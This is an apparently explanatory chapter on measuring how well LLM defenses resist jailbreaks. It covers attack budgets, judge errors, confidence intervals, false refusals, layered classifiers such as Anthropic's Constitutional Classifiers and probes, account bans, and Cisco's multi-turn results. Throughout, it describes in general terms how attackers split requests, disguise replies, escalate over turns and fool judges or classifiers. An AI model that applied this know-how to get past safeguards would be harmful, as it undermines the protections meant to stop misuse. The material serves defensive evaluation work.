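Since no formula can reliably convert one budget into another, a tester should measure the success rate at several budgets. Jain and colleagues did this with their contests between models by counting only the successes up to a given round:

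| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Claude after 10 rounds but less safe after 15. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but someone who chose the cutoff after seeing the results could report either model as safer. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore recommend fixing a series of budgets before the test.

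The curve takes little extra work to produce, because one long run also gives results for every shorter budget. The shorter-budget results are approximate, since an attacker that knew it had only three rounds might have been more direct.

If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the test stopped too early to show how far the attacker could get, but a flat curve may only mean that the attacker has run out of ideas. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues used mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. They suspect that extra queries would be better used for parallel searches than for extending one search.

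The budget should count every message sent to the defended system, including retries and abandoned conversations. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that two attacks with the same number of messages can still use very different amounts of computation, because one may use other models or long calculations to write each message.

The shop's threat model allows 40 turns per chat but doesn't limit the number of chats. The shop could decide in advance to give each attacker 100 chats, or up to 4,000 messages, and report the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 chats.

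### How judges go wrong

A judge can count a harmless reply as a success or miss a real one. Suppose the true success rate is *s*, the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of the failed attacks, and it misses a share *m* of the successful ones. On average, the measured rate will be

$$\text{measured ASR} = (1-m)\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this relation to show why a judge's overall accuracy is not enough. In their example, attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. For the first system, it misses 10% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, it misses 24% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

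False alarms matter most when a defense works well, because nearly all the replies are harmless. The judge in *ATTCK-R* wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless replies and missed about 15% of harmful ones, so a perfect defense would still appear to fail about 12% of the time. *ATTCK-R* estimates that judge errors shift its success rates by about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, the shift is that small only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%.

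A tester who knows the error rates can solve the formula for *s*:

$$s = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

With the same judge, a measured rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 11%. The correction works only if the judge's error rates are measured on the same defended system's replies to the same kinds of attack.

Judges differ in which kind of error they make more often. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared early judges with a majority vote of three experts. One judge missed 74% of the jailbreaks, and another had a false positive rate of 23%. In *MultiBreak*, Song and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a model made for this kind of labeling, flagged many harmless replies. GPT-4.1-mini raised far fewer false alarms but agreed less often with people. On two of their target models, two newer judges gave success rates that differed by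 about 30%.

A program that checks for exact text or actions can be wrong as well. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in 945 contests with their main check and 152 with a broader one that searched the whole reply. Claude had the lowest ASR under the main check, but GPT-5.4 had the lowest under the broader one. In one scenario, the main check ignored text that looked like part of a refusal. A word in the protected email address triggered that rule, so the check could miss a real leak. The broader check made different mistakes, such as counting replies that only repeated the attacker's own words.

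### Attacks that fool the judge

An attacker that searches for high scores will find replies that the judge overrates, not only replies that are really harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and an attack collects 50 replies per goal. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success on a goal is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64$$

A perfect defense would then appear to fail on 64% of the goals. A judge accurate enough for single replies may therefore be useless for picking the best of many.

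Nguyen and colleagues tested one such attack, which translated harmful requests into four less common languages and kept the highest-scoring reply. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also assessed how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the three target models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor harmful information.

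They also sent 50 unchanged requests to an old Llama 2 model 100 times each. The phrase-matching judge counted at least one success for every request, and the language model judge did so for half. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so the first figure is clearly too high. But the second figure suggests that a model which refuses a request once may not refuse it every time.

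Attackers trained against a judge can exploit its mistakes much more systematically. The reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues, for example, learned to repeat a phrase. A defense may then score low because the judge is weak. Even a separate final judge may make the same mistakes as the model that guided the attack, so people still have to read some of the replies.

### Human review and a second judge

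Before the test, the shop should write down what counts as success, with examples of borderline cases. People can then check the judge by scoring the same attacks themselves, without knowing its verdicts or whether the defense was on. The three reviewers in *TRAP* (2026) did not see the automated verdicts and used the same definition of success as the main model judges.

Reviewers should read every reply that the judge counted as a success and a random sample of those it counted as failures. Checking only the successes, as Nasr and colleagues did, removes false ones but can't reveal any that the judge missed. Reading both kinds of reply also shows whether the judge tends to overcount or undercount successes. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the main judge disagreed with the reviewers' consensus on 5 of 97 replies, and in all five it had counted a success that the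 reviewers rejected.

Human reviewers also disagree. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), a model judge agreed with each of two reviewers on 81% to 82% of replies, but the reviewers agreed with each other on only 76%. The paper presents this as evidence that the judge is reliable, though it could equally mean that the definition of harm left too much to personal opinion. Reviewers who often disagree should discuss the difficult cases and clarify the definition before anyone relies on their labels.

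A second automatic judge can help decide which replies people should read first. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of successes and wrongly flag 10% of failures, and their errors are independent. The choice of voting rule then makes a big difference:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 10% |
| At least two of three agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three agree | 0.1% | 27% |

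Judges built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that agreement among model judges is not enough to validate them. A second judge is more useful if it works differently, for example by checking for specific facts, and if people read the replies on which the two judges disagree.

Testers can score the shop's refund test mainly from the payment log. They should still read the chats behind any forbidden refunds, in case a bug in the test caused them, and check that the log recorded every payment.

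### Counting a goal as broken if any attack breaks it

A test with several attacks produces several success rates, and it is tempting to average them. In this invented example, four attacks each pursue the same five goals:

| Goal | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken | Held | Held | Held | Broken |
| 2 | Held | Broken | Held | Held | Broken |
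| 3 | Held | Held | Broken | Held | Broken |
| 4 | Held | Held | Held | Broken | Broken |
| 5 | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| **ASR** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

The average is 20%, but an attacker who can choose among the four can achieve 80% of the goals. The average can also fall when the tester adds a useless attack, although the defense is no safer. In symbols, if *c*(*a*, *i*) is 1 when attack *a* achieves goal *i* and 0 otherwise, the better measure for *n* goals is

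$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a\, c(a, i)$$

The share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds can never be lower than the success rate of the best single attack. The average across attacks can be much lower. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports that 30 attacks on gpt-oss-120b had an average success rate of about 9%. Half of them never succeeded, but one succeeded 82% of the time. Against GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5%, and individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%.

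Counting a goal as broken when any attack succeeds also gives the attacker the combined budget of all the attacks and gives the judge more chances to be wrong. The tester should therefore report the total budget and confirm at least one success for each broken goal.

Researchers should not score an attack they never ran as one that failed. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports a slightly higher number of harmful replies from Opus 4.8 than from Fable 5.1, but the researchers ran only two of their four kinds of attack on Fable 5.1. Those two allow the only direct comparison of the three models, and Fable 5.1, the newest, did worst. Attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time against it, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5.

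### How precise a success rate is

In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker tries to make a coding assistant reveal a password from another user's session. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 15 contests (60%) against Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 of 15 (7%) against GPT-5.4. With so few contests, luck could have changed either figure a lot, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 36% to 80% for Claude and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4.

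The intervals come from Wilson's formula, where *p̂* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

A simpler and more familiar formula would put GPT-5.4's rate between −6% and 19%, but a rate can't be negative. As *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) explains, Wilson's formula avoids this problem and remains fairly accurate for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.

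The two intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that Claude was weaker in this scenario. But Jain and colleagues had picked one of the largest gaps among 21 scenarios, and the largest gaps in a small test are often partly due to luck, so they repeated the scenario with 60 contests per model. Claude lost 50% of them and GPT-5.4 lost 10%, a somewhat smaller but clearly real gap.

In a further test of 60 contests per model, with Opus as the only attacker, GPT-5.4 lost 23% of its contests and Claude lost 63%. A confidence interval covers only chance variation within one set-up. Changing the attacker, judge or budget can move the true rate outside that interval.

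The formula also assumes independent trials. Twenty attempts at each of 12 goals make 240 trials, but if the defense handles each goal consistently, the test provides little more information than 12 trials would. *PACE* (2026) therefore resamples whole tasks when several attacks share a task. The tester repeatedly draws a random set of tasks, with all their attempts, and measures how much the success rate varies between draws. Jain and colleagues used a similar method when they replayed successful attacks on the same model, and got an interval of 58% to 76%. Treating all the replays as independent would have given about 60% to 74%, which is too narrow.

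### What zero successes can show

Suppose the shop runs 240 independent attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution to

$$(1-p)^{240} = 0.05$$

This gives *p* ≈ 1.2%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. Even a rate of 1.2% could be serious, because an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

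The limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If the shop sent 240 scripted messages, it has learned almost nothing about an attacker who reads the replies. In Jain and colleagues' control experiment, the attacker without a record of its earlier attempts won none of its 36 contests, which puts an upper limit of about 10% on its success rate. The attacker that had such a record won 36% of the time, far above that limit.

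Attacks can also score zero because of how the judge counts successes. In a scenario about confidential supplier information, Jain and colleagues found no successes in 45 contests with their main check, but 24 with a broader one. Some of those 24 may have been harmless repetition, but the zero clearly did not prove safety.

Crashes can also make results misleading. If the defended system times out and the tester counts this as a failed attack, an unreliable defense will look secure. *PACE* reports the rate of technical failures separately and removes a result from its main table if more than 5% of the trials failed this way. In Jain and colleagues' open competition, the gap between the strongest and weakest defensive set-ups was 44.7 percentage points under the original labels. It shrank to 26.5 points after they rechecked the results and excluded 838 contests in which the defender's software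 had failed.

### Measuring false refusals

A defense that refuses everything would stop every attack, so the shop also has to measure the false refusal rate. It should measure this rate with and without the defense, because the underlying model may already refuse some harmless requests. The difference between the two rates is the increase caused by the defense. The shop should use the same version and settings of the defense as in the attack test. Otherwise, it could measure security with a strict filter and false refusals with a lenient one. Nasr and colleagues note that some filters offered a little protection, but that this protection might disappear if someone adjusted the filters to block only an acceptable number of harmless requests.

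Even a low false positive rate matters because most customers are honest. If 10 of the shop's 100,000 monthly chats are attacks and the defense wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will turn away about 1,000 honest customers to stop at most 10 attackers. That may be worthwhile for a service that could help someone build a weapon, but probably not for a shop that could lose $200 per refund.

The chance of at least one false refusal grows with the length of a conversation, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of tries. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages will interrupt about 9.5% of harmless 20-message conversations if its errors are independent. The shop should therefore test whole conversations and count how many customers got what they needed.

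Retries can hide false refusals, which matter because a customer who gets a useless first answer may leave. In Jain and colleagues' competition, a set-up passed a harmless test if a model judged its answer responsive and helpful. Each set-up had up to three attempts, with a new question each time. The median team passed 96.6% of the tests on the first attempt and 99.1% with retries. One team's score rose from 70.8% to 89.6%.

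The teams with lower attack success rates were not noticeably less helpful, so security didn't seem to reduce helpfulness much. However, the harmless tests used different tasks from the attack tests, and the researchers couldn't confirm that each team used the same version of its setup for both.

Jain and colleagues also checked whether the paragraph telling models to distrust later additions that contradict the original task made them less helpful on harmless requests. GPT-5.4 judged 22 of 30 answers helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. This is reassuring, but the test could easily have missed a moderate loss of helpfulness, because 22 of 30 has a confidence interval of about 56% to 86% even if all the answers are independent.

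Harmless requests are most informative when they resemble the attacks the defense is meant to stop. A good test for that paragraph would include documents with genuine late corrections, which a model should accept. For the shop, it would include customers who have lost a card, mistyped a code or changed their mind halfway through a refund.

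## Testing layered safeguards in a deployed system

The developer of a large chatbot service usually trains its model to refuse harmful requests, filters the model's inputs and outputs, and closes accounts that repeatedly misuse the service. An attacker has to get past all of these layers, so a tester has to find out how they work together. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, which it built mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

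### The 2025 version

The 2025 version added two classifiers to Claude, each a language model trained to recognize harmful text. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked Claude's reply as Claude wrote it, without access to the prompt. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

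Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic was more worried about universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on many forbidden questions, because someone building a weapon needs more than one answer. It offered rewards for breaking the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the human effort at over 3,700 hours.

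One success in 3,700 hours is a good result, but further testing revealed more weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another round of attacks on Anthropic's implementation of the same design. The attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which they estimated took an average of 27 hours each.

### Why the 2026 version reads both sides

Many of the weaknesses came from checking the prompt and the reply separately. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text. Others got Claude to answer in substitute words or riddles, which seemed harmless when a classifier checked the reply without the prompt.

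Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt first, then repeatedly checks the reply in the context of the conversation as Claude writes it. The context helps because a coded reply is easier to recognize alongside the message that set up the code.

Such disguises also make Claude's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers and still receive a poor answer. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

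The exchange classifier took about 50% more computing than the old pair. To save money, the final system begins with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside Claude as it writes:

$$p_t = \sigma\left(W^\top \psi_t + b\right)$$

Here *ψₜ* is the list of Claude's internal values at token *t*, and *W* and *b* are numbers learned from labeled examples. The function *σ* turns the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation, because Claude has already calculated *ψₜ* to write the reply. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't set it off.

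If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

About 5.5% of traffic gets this second check. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only passes exchanges on and never refuses them itself.

### What the red-teaming found

Participants received eight target questions about weapons and had to find one strategy that got the system to answer all of them in detail. Language models graded each answer against a list of key facts. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards, and an attack that produced such answers to more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". The largest reward for an attack on the final system was $35,000.

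| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final 2026 system, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

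People spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. The person who found its one serious weakness needed 30 hours, longer than the quickest discovery took against any other system. Nobody in the program found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions.

Dividing by the number of attempts makes it possible to compare campaigns of different sizes, but a rate based on one weakness is very imprecise. If the final system were exactly as weak as the first one in the table, testers should have found about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. Treating discoveries as independent, the chance of finding no more than one would be

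$$e^{-3.7}\,(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

A system no better than the old one would therefore do this well about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the conditions between campaigns by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with grading guides, and paying more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. The final system is probably stronger, but these numbers are not enough to conclude that it is nearly four times as strong.

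The time to first discovery has a similar problem because it depends on how many people are looking and how skilled they are. The participants also reported their own hours.

To measure the refusal rate, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. The original 2025 system had refused 0.38%, but Anthropic's later implementation of that design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

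Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers refusals across all traffic, so some of them were presumably correct. A biologist would probably see a higher refusal rate than the average customer, because in an earlier comparison the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did.

### Hours survived and the attackers who tried

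In 569,000 attempts, the participants found no universal jailbreak against the two exchange classifiers run in sequence. Experts working outside the reward program found some, but needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that succeeded against the earlier Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5.

The thousands of hours of attacks that the earlier classifiers had withstood thus showed how well they resisted those particular people, with the tools and rewards those people had, but not how they would fare against a different kind of attacker. The same applies to the 1,736 hours for the final system.

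AISI's attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and the classifiers may still do that well.

The number of hours needed to break a model's safeguards also means little unless the subject is specified. In the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on AISI's red team, explains that the team needed about five hours to get one model to answer forbidden biology questions but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer had put most of its effort into biology. The team had broken every model it had tested, though some had become much harder to break.

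### Flags, bans and accounts

AISI's attack used about 660,000 queries against Constitutional Classifiers and 800,000 against GPT-5's classifier, and triggered a great many flags. The companies had exempted AISI's accounts from bans, which was a sensible way to test the classifiers themselves, but AISI notes that repeated flags would probably have gotten a normal account banned. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

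A rough calculation shows how much bans could matter. If an attack needs *N* queries, a share *f* of them raise flags, and the service closes an account after *k* flags, then

$$\text{accounts needed} \approx \frac{N f}{k}$$

Suppose the service flags half of an attacker's 660,000 queries and bans an account after ten flags. The attacker would need about 33,000 accounts. If the service flags only 1% of the queries and bans an account after 100 flags, 66 accounts would be enough. But the ten-flag limit would also ban an honest company that sends 20,000 requests if one in 2,000 is wrongly flagged.

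Bans hinder finding an attack more than using it, because the attacker can pass a finished attack to someone with a clean record. A tester should run the search with bans on, then try any finished attack from a new account. The tester should report how many forbidden answers the attacker got before each ban and how many accounts the whole attack used up.

Information about an account can also help determine whether a request is harmful. Anthropic explained its cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, by pointing out that professional security testers do many of the same things as criminals, and that the difference is who does the work and with whose permission. No classifier can reliably determine this from the text alone, so Anthropic planned to block the riskiest requests until it could better limit access to people it trusted.

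Anthropic also acts against users directly. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes a September 2026 case in which the company blocked scientists over work that could have supported weapons development. A test that exempts every account from being blocked leaves out part of the real defense.

### Testing layers singly and together

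Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula, when either layer can block an attack, is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

The last term is the share of attacks that the second layer misses among those the first has already missed. It equals 10% only if the layers make unrelated mistakes. How the layers are connected also matters:

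| Two layers that each miss 10% | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Either can block, and their mistakes are unrelated | 1% |
| Either can block, but both miss the same attacks | 10% |
| The second checks only what the first flags, and misses 10% of that | 19% |

The final 2026 system works roughly like the last row. An attack that keeps the probe's score below the threshold never reaches the second classifier, so the developer has to set that threshold low. In all three cases, an adaptive attacker can reuse any attack that gets through, so the true success rate could be far above these figures.

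Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers' mistakes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers. This is a good reason to use layers that work differently. But the comparison was a static test, because nobody had designed those attacks against the combination.

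In another recent layer, Claude itself judges each conversation after it replies. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that on Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with 1% false alarms. It caught 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June, it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

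The 78% is measured against another classifier's labels, though, so attacks that fool both don't count as misses. The judge is also the same model the attacker has just been manipulating, and it reads the same conversation. An adaptive test should check whether an attacker who has manipulated the model can also influence its assessment.

A tester can separate the contributions of the layers by switching them on and off:

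| What is on | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| The model alone | Whether the attacks work without any outside protection |
| The model and one layer, for each layer in turn | What that layer stops by itself |
| Everything except one layer | How much the system depends on that layer |
| Everything, including account bans | How well the real service resists |

The attacker should adapt again for each row, because attacks designed for the model alone are only a static test of the full system. Successful attacks on single layers are a useful starting point, since an attacker may be able to defeat the layers one at a time and then combine the attacks. AISI did something similar, using a separate, much simpler jailbreak to get past the main model's refusals.

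For the online shop, the tester would switch the system prompt, the monitor and the payment program's card check on and off. If every forbidden refund gets past the first two and only the card check stops it, the shop has only one working defense. It may decide that one is enough, but it should then test that check very carefully.

### Retesting after a patch or an update

A test result applies to one version of a system, and versions change quickly. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that Fable 5 hands certain risky queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these handovers for biology by about 85%. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 in November.

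The August change was good for honest users, but fewer handovers could mean either a more accurate filter or a more lenient one. Only a new round of attacks can show which. The tester also has to read the less capable model's replies, because a handover isn't a refusal.

Patches also need to be tested against adaptive attackers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that the patch works against the attack it was made for, but it may not stop adapted versions. Old attacks mostly failed on Google's Gemini 2.5, while newly adapted ones often succeeded. Anthropic and OpenAI have added protections against AISI's attack, but AISI regards it as a general method that a single patch won't remove.

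After any change to the model, prompt, filters, thresholds or tools, the tester should do four things:

- Replay every attack that has ever worked, to make sure that old weaknesses haven't returned.
- Give an adaptive attacker a fresh budget and a description of the change.
- Measure false refusals again on the new version.
- Test the complete service, not just the part that changed.

The last step matters because a fault in how the parts connect can defeat a good classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks. Replacing the model can also affect a layer that nobody meant to change. The probe, for example, reads the internal values of one particular model, so a developer who replaces that model has to train and test a new probe.

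A small shop can't repeat a full red-teaming exercise every week. It could replay old attacks automatically after every change and run the adaptive test only when it adopts a new model, gives the system new permissions such as issuing larger refunds, or changes the defense itself.

### Cisco's tests

The network equipment company Cisco has tested many models in both single prompts and conversations. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's report from May, covers 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The researchers also held 1,456 conversations across all the models, in which the attacker could rephrase refused requests, adopt a role, split up a task or escalate gradually. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against six of the models:

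| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would seem about equally resistant to a buyer who looked only at the single-prompt results. In the two Grok rows, turning on reasoning halved the attack success rate in conversation, so a change of settings calls for a new test.

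Nova 2 Lite and Amazon's two other models did better in conversations than against single prompts. Since a conversational attacker can also send single prompts, either the conversational attacks on these models were weak or the two tests had different goals. The two sets of attacks seem to cover different subjects, so different goals may explain part of the gap. That also makes the increases for the remaining models less certain.

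The success rates are per attack, and each conversation contained almost five attacks on average, so an 11% rate could mean that anywhere from about 11% to 54% of conversations included a success. Cisco had also chosen its prompts partly because they tended to work, and Conley and Chang used the success labels without rechecking them. Most importantly, the models were tested without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so the results show what the outer layers have to deal with, not how often an attack on the whole service would succeed.

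In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco's researchers had gradually steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into giving information about biological weapons within five turns. This is evidence that such an attack can work in a short conversation, but not of how often it works. The headline's 88% figure matches the result for Grok 4.1 Fast in the May report, which covered many kinds of harm, so the figure probably isn't specific to biological weapons.

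### Conversations in recent system cards

Developers usually publish a system card that describes a new model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results from tests of harmful requests made over several turns of conversation. The two products use the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran the multi-turn tests on Mythos 5.1, which did about as well as the previous Mythos. On single harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

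These results mainly describe the model, so they don't measure how well Fable 5.1's extra safeguards hold up over a long conversation. Anthropic tested those safeguards separately and found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category for cybersecurity. It also tested one other layer, the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt. These instructions improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in single messages and over several turns.

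In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 over several turns, but sometimes gave longer and more detailed replies than it should have. A judge that only checks for refusals could miss that difference.

For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also updated its multi-turn test on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new kinds of misuse. After such an update, a developer has to run both the old and new models on the updated test to compare them.

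The Mythos 5.1 card also reports that the model accepts claims of permission it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Talos found that real attackers relied on such claims more than on any other approach, so a multi-turn test should include them even though they require no special skill.

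## Writing and judging a defense evaluation

After testing its assistant, the shop has to write up the results for people who took no part in the tests. The results don't cover attacks that nobody tried, so readers need enough detail to judge how hard the testers worked and how far to trust a low attack success rate.

### What to report, and why

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
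| A claim that a test could disprove | Nobody can check "resists manipulation", but one forbidden refund disproves "no attacker within these limits can get one". |
| The threat model | It settles which successful attacks count against the claim. |
| Attacks designed for this defense | Old attacks may fail for reasons that a small change would remove. |
| Failed attempts | Readers can tell a serious attack from a badly run one, and outsiders can see what is left to try. |
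| Success rates at several budgets | A single figure hides whether the attacker was still making progress when the test stopped. |
| Checks on the judge | A judge's mistakes can make a defense look much stronger or weaker than it is. |
| False refusals | A defense that blocks everyone would pass every attack test. |
| Code, or access for outsiders | Someone with no stake in the defense can look for the attack its developers missed. |

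Most of this list goes back to 2019, when Carlini and colleagues collected the mistakes they had seen in tests of image defenses. They wanted developers who had built a defense to then try as hard as possible to show that it didn't work.

The third item depends on the order of events. Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if someone built it after the developer had fully specified the defense. If the developer then changes the defense, even to fix a weakness found in testing, the attackers have to start again with knowledge of the change. A write-up should therefore state which version the attackers studied and whether anything changed afterwards.

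Evaluations need to describe failed attacks in more detail than they usually do. Carlini's team warn that attacks often fail only because they were run incorrectly, so they ask for the settings of every attack. They prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defense, to a long one of similar, unadapted attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defenses, they described where they suspected each defense was weak and then the steps they took, in order. A developer whose attacks all failed can do the same, listing each suspected weakness, the attack on it and the apparent reason the attack failed.

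To check an attack's budget, the 2019 guidance suggests doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. A tester can do the same with chats or retries. Recent work on jailbreaks adds that budgets have to be comparable between attacks. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that two attacks can share goals and a judge but have very different resources, because many studies leave each attack at its original settings. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) states its budgets, such as 5 queries per run for one group of prompt templates and 80 for TAP, so readers can see that TAP had 16 times as many queries.

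The right unit of effort also depends on the attack. *TRACE* (2026) compares how much effort attackers need against different defenses. For X-Teaming and Crescendo, it counts turns, and a failed conversation counts as the full limit of 7 or 10 turns. For some other attacks, which take roughly a fixed number of turns per attempt, it counts attempts, up to three. For attacks that search back and forth without a fixed series of turns, it counts rounds of the search.

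The 2019 guidance was written for labeled pictures, so it includes no checks on a judge. It calls for reporting accuracy on unaltered pictures. For a defense that rejects suspicious inputs, it also suggests a curve showing how many harmless inputs the defense rejects at each level of strictness. The shop could publish a similar curve for its monitor, with the attack success rate alongside, so that another business could see how much protection it would get at a false refusal rate it could accept.

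For conversations, Zhang and colleagues ask testers to control budgets as well as report them, and their comparison of three judges shows why the write-up should also name the judge. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded each attack result with its target model, judge, attacker access and number of attempts, and each defense result with the resulting loss of usefulness. When a study left out such details, they drew only a narrower conclusion from it, as any reader can.

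Outsiders need a way to attack the defense themselves. Carlini's team recommend releasing the code, the exact model tested and a simple command that runs the whole defense. A company that keeps its model private can give testers access instead. NIST (2026) describes agreements that let its AI testing center, CAISI, use companies' models before and after release. The agreements waive the terms of service so CAISI can try to jailbreak the models.

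### Why a complete checklist is not proof

Carlini and colleagues called the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expected some useless defenses to pass every item, and they noted that one of the strongest defenses of the time, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not pass them all. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly.

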